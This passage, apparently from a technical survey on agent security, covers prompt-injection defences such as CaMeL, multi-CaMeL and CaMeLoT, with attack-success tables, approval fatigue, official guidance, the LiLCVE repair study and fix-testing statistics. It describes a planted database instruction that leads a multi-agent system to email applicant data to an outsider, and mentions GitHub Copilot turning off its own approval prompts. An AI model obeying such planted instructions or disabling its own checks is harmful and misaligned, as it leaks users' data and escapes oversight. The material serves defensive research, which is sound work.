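Peters-Gill and colleagues examined systems in which one agent delegates work to others. In their demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database did not change the first two agents' plans, but it ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words and added a step to its plan that emailed the data to an outsider.

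The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes between agents. They also prove that if a system has at least two agents, one tool that returns untrusted data, and agents able to pass on what they read, then some user request will put untrusted text into an agent's instructions. Many other requests may be safe.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents.

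| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The tests ran without data-flow policies, so they mainly measured whether an attacker could add or change steps. The last row can't show whether CaMeL helped GPT-5.5, because no attack in the benchmark worked on that model even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

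On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in industrial asset management, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest two. The researchers call the loss for the strongest models modest, but a combined drop of about 14 points is large for an agent that only labels mail. It is easier to justify for one that can make payments.

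Many of the failures occurred because the agent discovered partway through that it needed an extra step. In others, one agent couldn't find the data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, which the coordinator's fixed plan used without detecting the mismatch. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

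CaMeL's guarantee also depends on correct labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* showed that the interpreter can miss an indirect influence. Suppose a plan sets the recipient to the manager, then changes it to the company's lawyer if an email mentions a contract. Both addresses are trusted, but the email determines which one the agent uses. If the email doesn't mention a contract, the manager's address may keep its trusted label even though the choice depended on the email. Multi-CaMeL has the same weakness. An attacker still can't introduce a third address this way, but might choose between the two in the plan.

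### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies when the program reaches a tool call. An agent that investigates security alerts may therefore spend a long time on analysis and then fail at the last step, disconnecting a computer, because it lacks approval. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs.

CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of the states the program could pass through. A model checker, which is software that examines every path through such a map, then tests it against rules such as

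$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted}).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens. CaMeL can't naturally express this kind of rule because it checks each call when it occurs. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that violates the rule, which the privileged model can use to revise the plan.

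To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT assumes that any loop in the plan may repeat or stop at any point. This assumption covers every real run, but CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans because of it. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still can't be checked until the program runs.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate graphical interfaces. The design restricts how the plan can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks to that model's answers, but it does not add data-flow policies. This gives a weaker guarantee than a rule on recipients would, because an attacker may be able to fool the checks too.

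### Approval prompts and fatigue

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, CaMeL may ask the user to approve it. Approval works only if the user reads the request and recognises the danger. The CaMeL paper warns of "user fatigue", and Willison writes that people who receive constant requests may start agreeing to all of them. He mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025, when he was tired from jet lag.

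These are arguments from experience, and neither source measures how often people approve an agent's action without reading it. A product's overall approval rate wouldn't show this either. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a user who never reads the requests approves 100% of them, while a perfectly careful user approves 99.9%. To measure this, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them.

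With the same numbers, a user who approves everything is right 999 times out of 1,000 and saves time on each request, which is why the habit forms. If a user examines a share $q$ of the requests and recognises every harmful one among them, a share $1-q$ of harmful actions gets through. More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe if they reduce $q$ enough.

Developers can reduce approval prompts by asking users only about actions that are hard to reverse or that depend on untrusted data. In CaMeL, for example, a message to a known colleague can go out without a prompt. The runtime should show the actual recipient and contents instead of the model's description, since a manipulated model may describe the action misleadingly.

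### Official guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Under the guidance, organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. This advice rules out many products in earlier sections, such as assistants that search a company's mail or customer records.

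Its recommendations cover every class of repair in the table above. The strongest ones limit what an agent can do even if the model is fooled:

- Developers should define explicit control flows so that an agent can't go beyond its authorised actions.
- Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Examples include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.
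- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their own logs.
- Organisations should start with little access and autonomy, extend both gradually, and be able to return the agent to an earlier state.

A ban on changing privileges would have prevented the attack in which GitHub Copilot turned off its own approval prompts. Other recommendations are weaker, such as written "do-not-do" rules and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. An attacker may fool the second agent too. The guidance says that input controls can only "partially mitigate" common risks, but it otherwise barely ranks its recommendations by strength, so a small company could adopt several of the easy ones and remain exposed.

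NIST is working on more detailed guidance. Its SP 800-53 catalogue lists security controls for information systems, and an "overlay" adapts them to a particular type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. (The project took its current name in October, after an executive order required US agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) On 20 October, the project page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

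Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests that companies and other groups made to NIST, which include an overlay for agents, narrowly limited credentials, human oversight that increases with risk, and standard evaluations. Respondents also asked for a "deterministic" layer to enforce policy, meaning ordinary software, such as CaMeL's interpreter, that always gives the same output for the same input.

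### LiLCVE: why patches fail

Many flaws in this area are in ordinary code that handles a model's output, and developers increasingly use AI to repair code. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tested how well AI repairs such flaws. They started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 vulnerabilities recorded for them in three public databases. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand and kept 116.

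In 41 of these, an attack works only if a language model takes part, for example by writing a malicious database query that the software then runs. The other 75 are flaws in AI-related software that an attacker can exploit without involving the model, such as a bug in loading files. The collection, called LiLCVE, contains only recorded flaws that developers have fixed, so it leaves out agent failures that nobody knows how to fix.

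The researchers tested five automated repair tools on the flaws, running each tool with four models. Two of the tools work only on Python, so they attempted fewer flaws. A repair counted as successful only if the software built correctly, every attack in the test set failed and every legitimate feature in the tests still worked. On average, the 20 combinations of tool and model repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that involve a model and 36.6% of the other 75.

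| How the model's output causes harm | Flaws | Successful repair attempts, all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The software runs code or a formula that the model wrote | 20 | 34% |
| A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 | 12% |
| The model selects a tool or its arguments | 7 | 10% |
| The software displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | 8% |
| The software parses the output or passes it to another function | 3 | 55% |

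The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% of the flaws that involve a model. Today's best models are considerably stronger, so these rates probably understate what current tools can do.

It is also uncertain how much a model's involvement itself makes a flaw harder to repair. The odds of a successful repair for flaws that involve a model were 0.58 times those for other flaws, or 0.78 times after Ma and colleagues adjusted for every factor they considered, including programming language, severity and year. They take the adjusted figure as confirmation because it is still below 1, but if its margin of error is similar to that of the first figure, it is also compatible with no difference. The developers' own repairs were larger for flaws that involve a model, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for other flaws.

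Of 571 failed attempts to fix the 41 flaws, 219 produced a patch that kept the software's features working but still let at least one attack through. Another 120 stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate feature, and 102 produced no usable patch.

A flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, shows both problems. An attacker could get the model to write a query that made the database create files. One repair tool searched the query for dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database control that blocks the dangerous operation regardless of the query's wording.

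In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, the model's output could carry a malicious script into the user's browser. The automated patch cleaned messages at one point in the code and stopped three versions of the attack, but a fourth got through because messages in a certain format skipped that point. The developers' repair cleaned every message just before the program displayed it. In both programs, the successful repair was made where the harm would occur, which every version of the attack had to reach.

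### How to tell whether a fix works

Ma and colleagues tested the patches by giving the software fixed examples of malicious output, instead of using a live model, and checking whether it handled them safely. Developers of other agents can do the same. If a fix is supposed to stop an email agent from writing to addresses found in incoming mail, a tester can give the runtime a tool call that tries to do so. The runtime should refuse it every time. If it sends the message, the fix relies on the model never writing that call, and the vulnerability remains.

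The tester should then look for other ways to cause the same harm, such as a calendar invitation, a shared document or an image link, because blocking one tool call is only weak evidence that the others are safe. The tester should also run ordinary tasks to check that the fix hasn't broken them, since an agent that can't send any email would pass every attack test.

Some fixes only change how the model behaves, so the tester has to estimate the probability that an attack still succeeds. The test should vary the attack's wording, its position in the context, the channel it arrives through and the action it requests, because replaying the original attack is not enough. It should also include an adaptive attacker who knows about the fix. The tester should run the same attacks on the old version, since a low success rate on the new one is little evidence that the fix works if the attacks never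 succeeded before it.

If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the 949 attacks in the multi-CaMeL tests, this is about 0.3%. But repeating one text many times provides less evidence than trying many texts. If a tester runs $v$ texts $r$ times each, and outcomes for the same text have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth roughly

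$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{vr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With 30 texts, 10 runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those in the test.

The public notice for a fix should therefore state what the fix blocks and which attacks still succeed, as well as the version number. For the email agent, it might say that the runtime now blocks mail to addresses taken from incoming messages, and that testers confirmed this by giving the runtime the forbidden calls directly. It might add that an adaptive attacker still corrupted summaries in 12 of 400 attempts, using 80 different texts against a named model version. A customer could then let the agent send routine summaries but check any that mention a payment.
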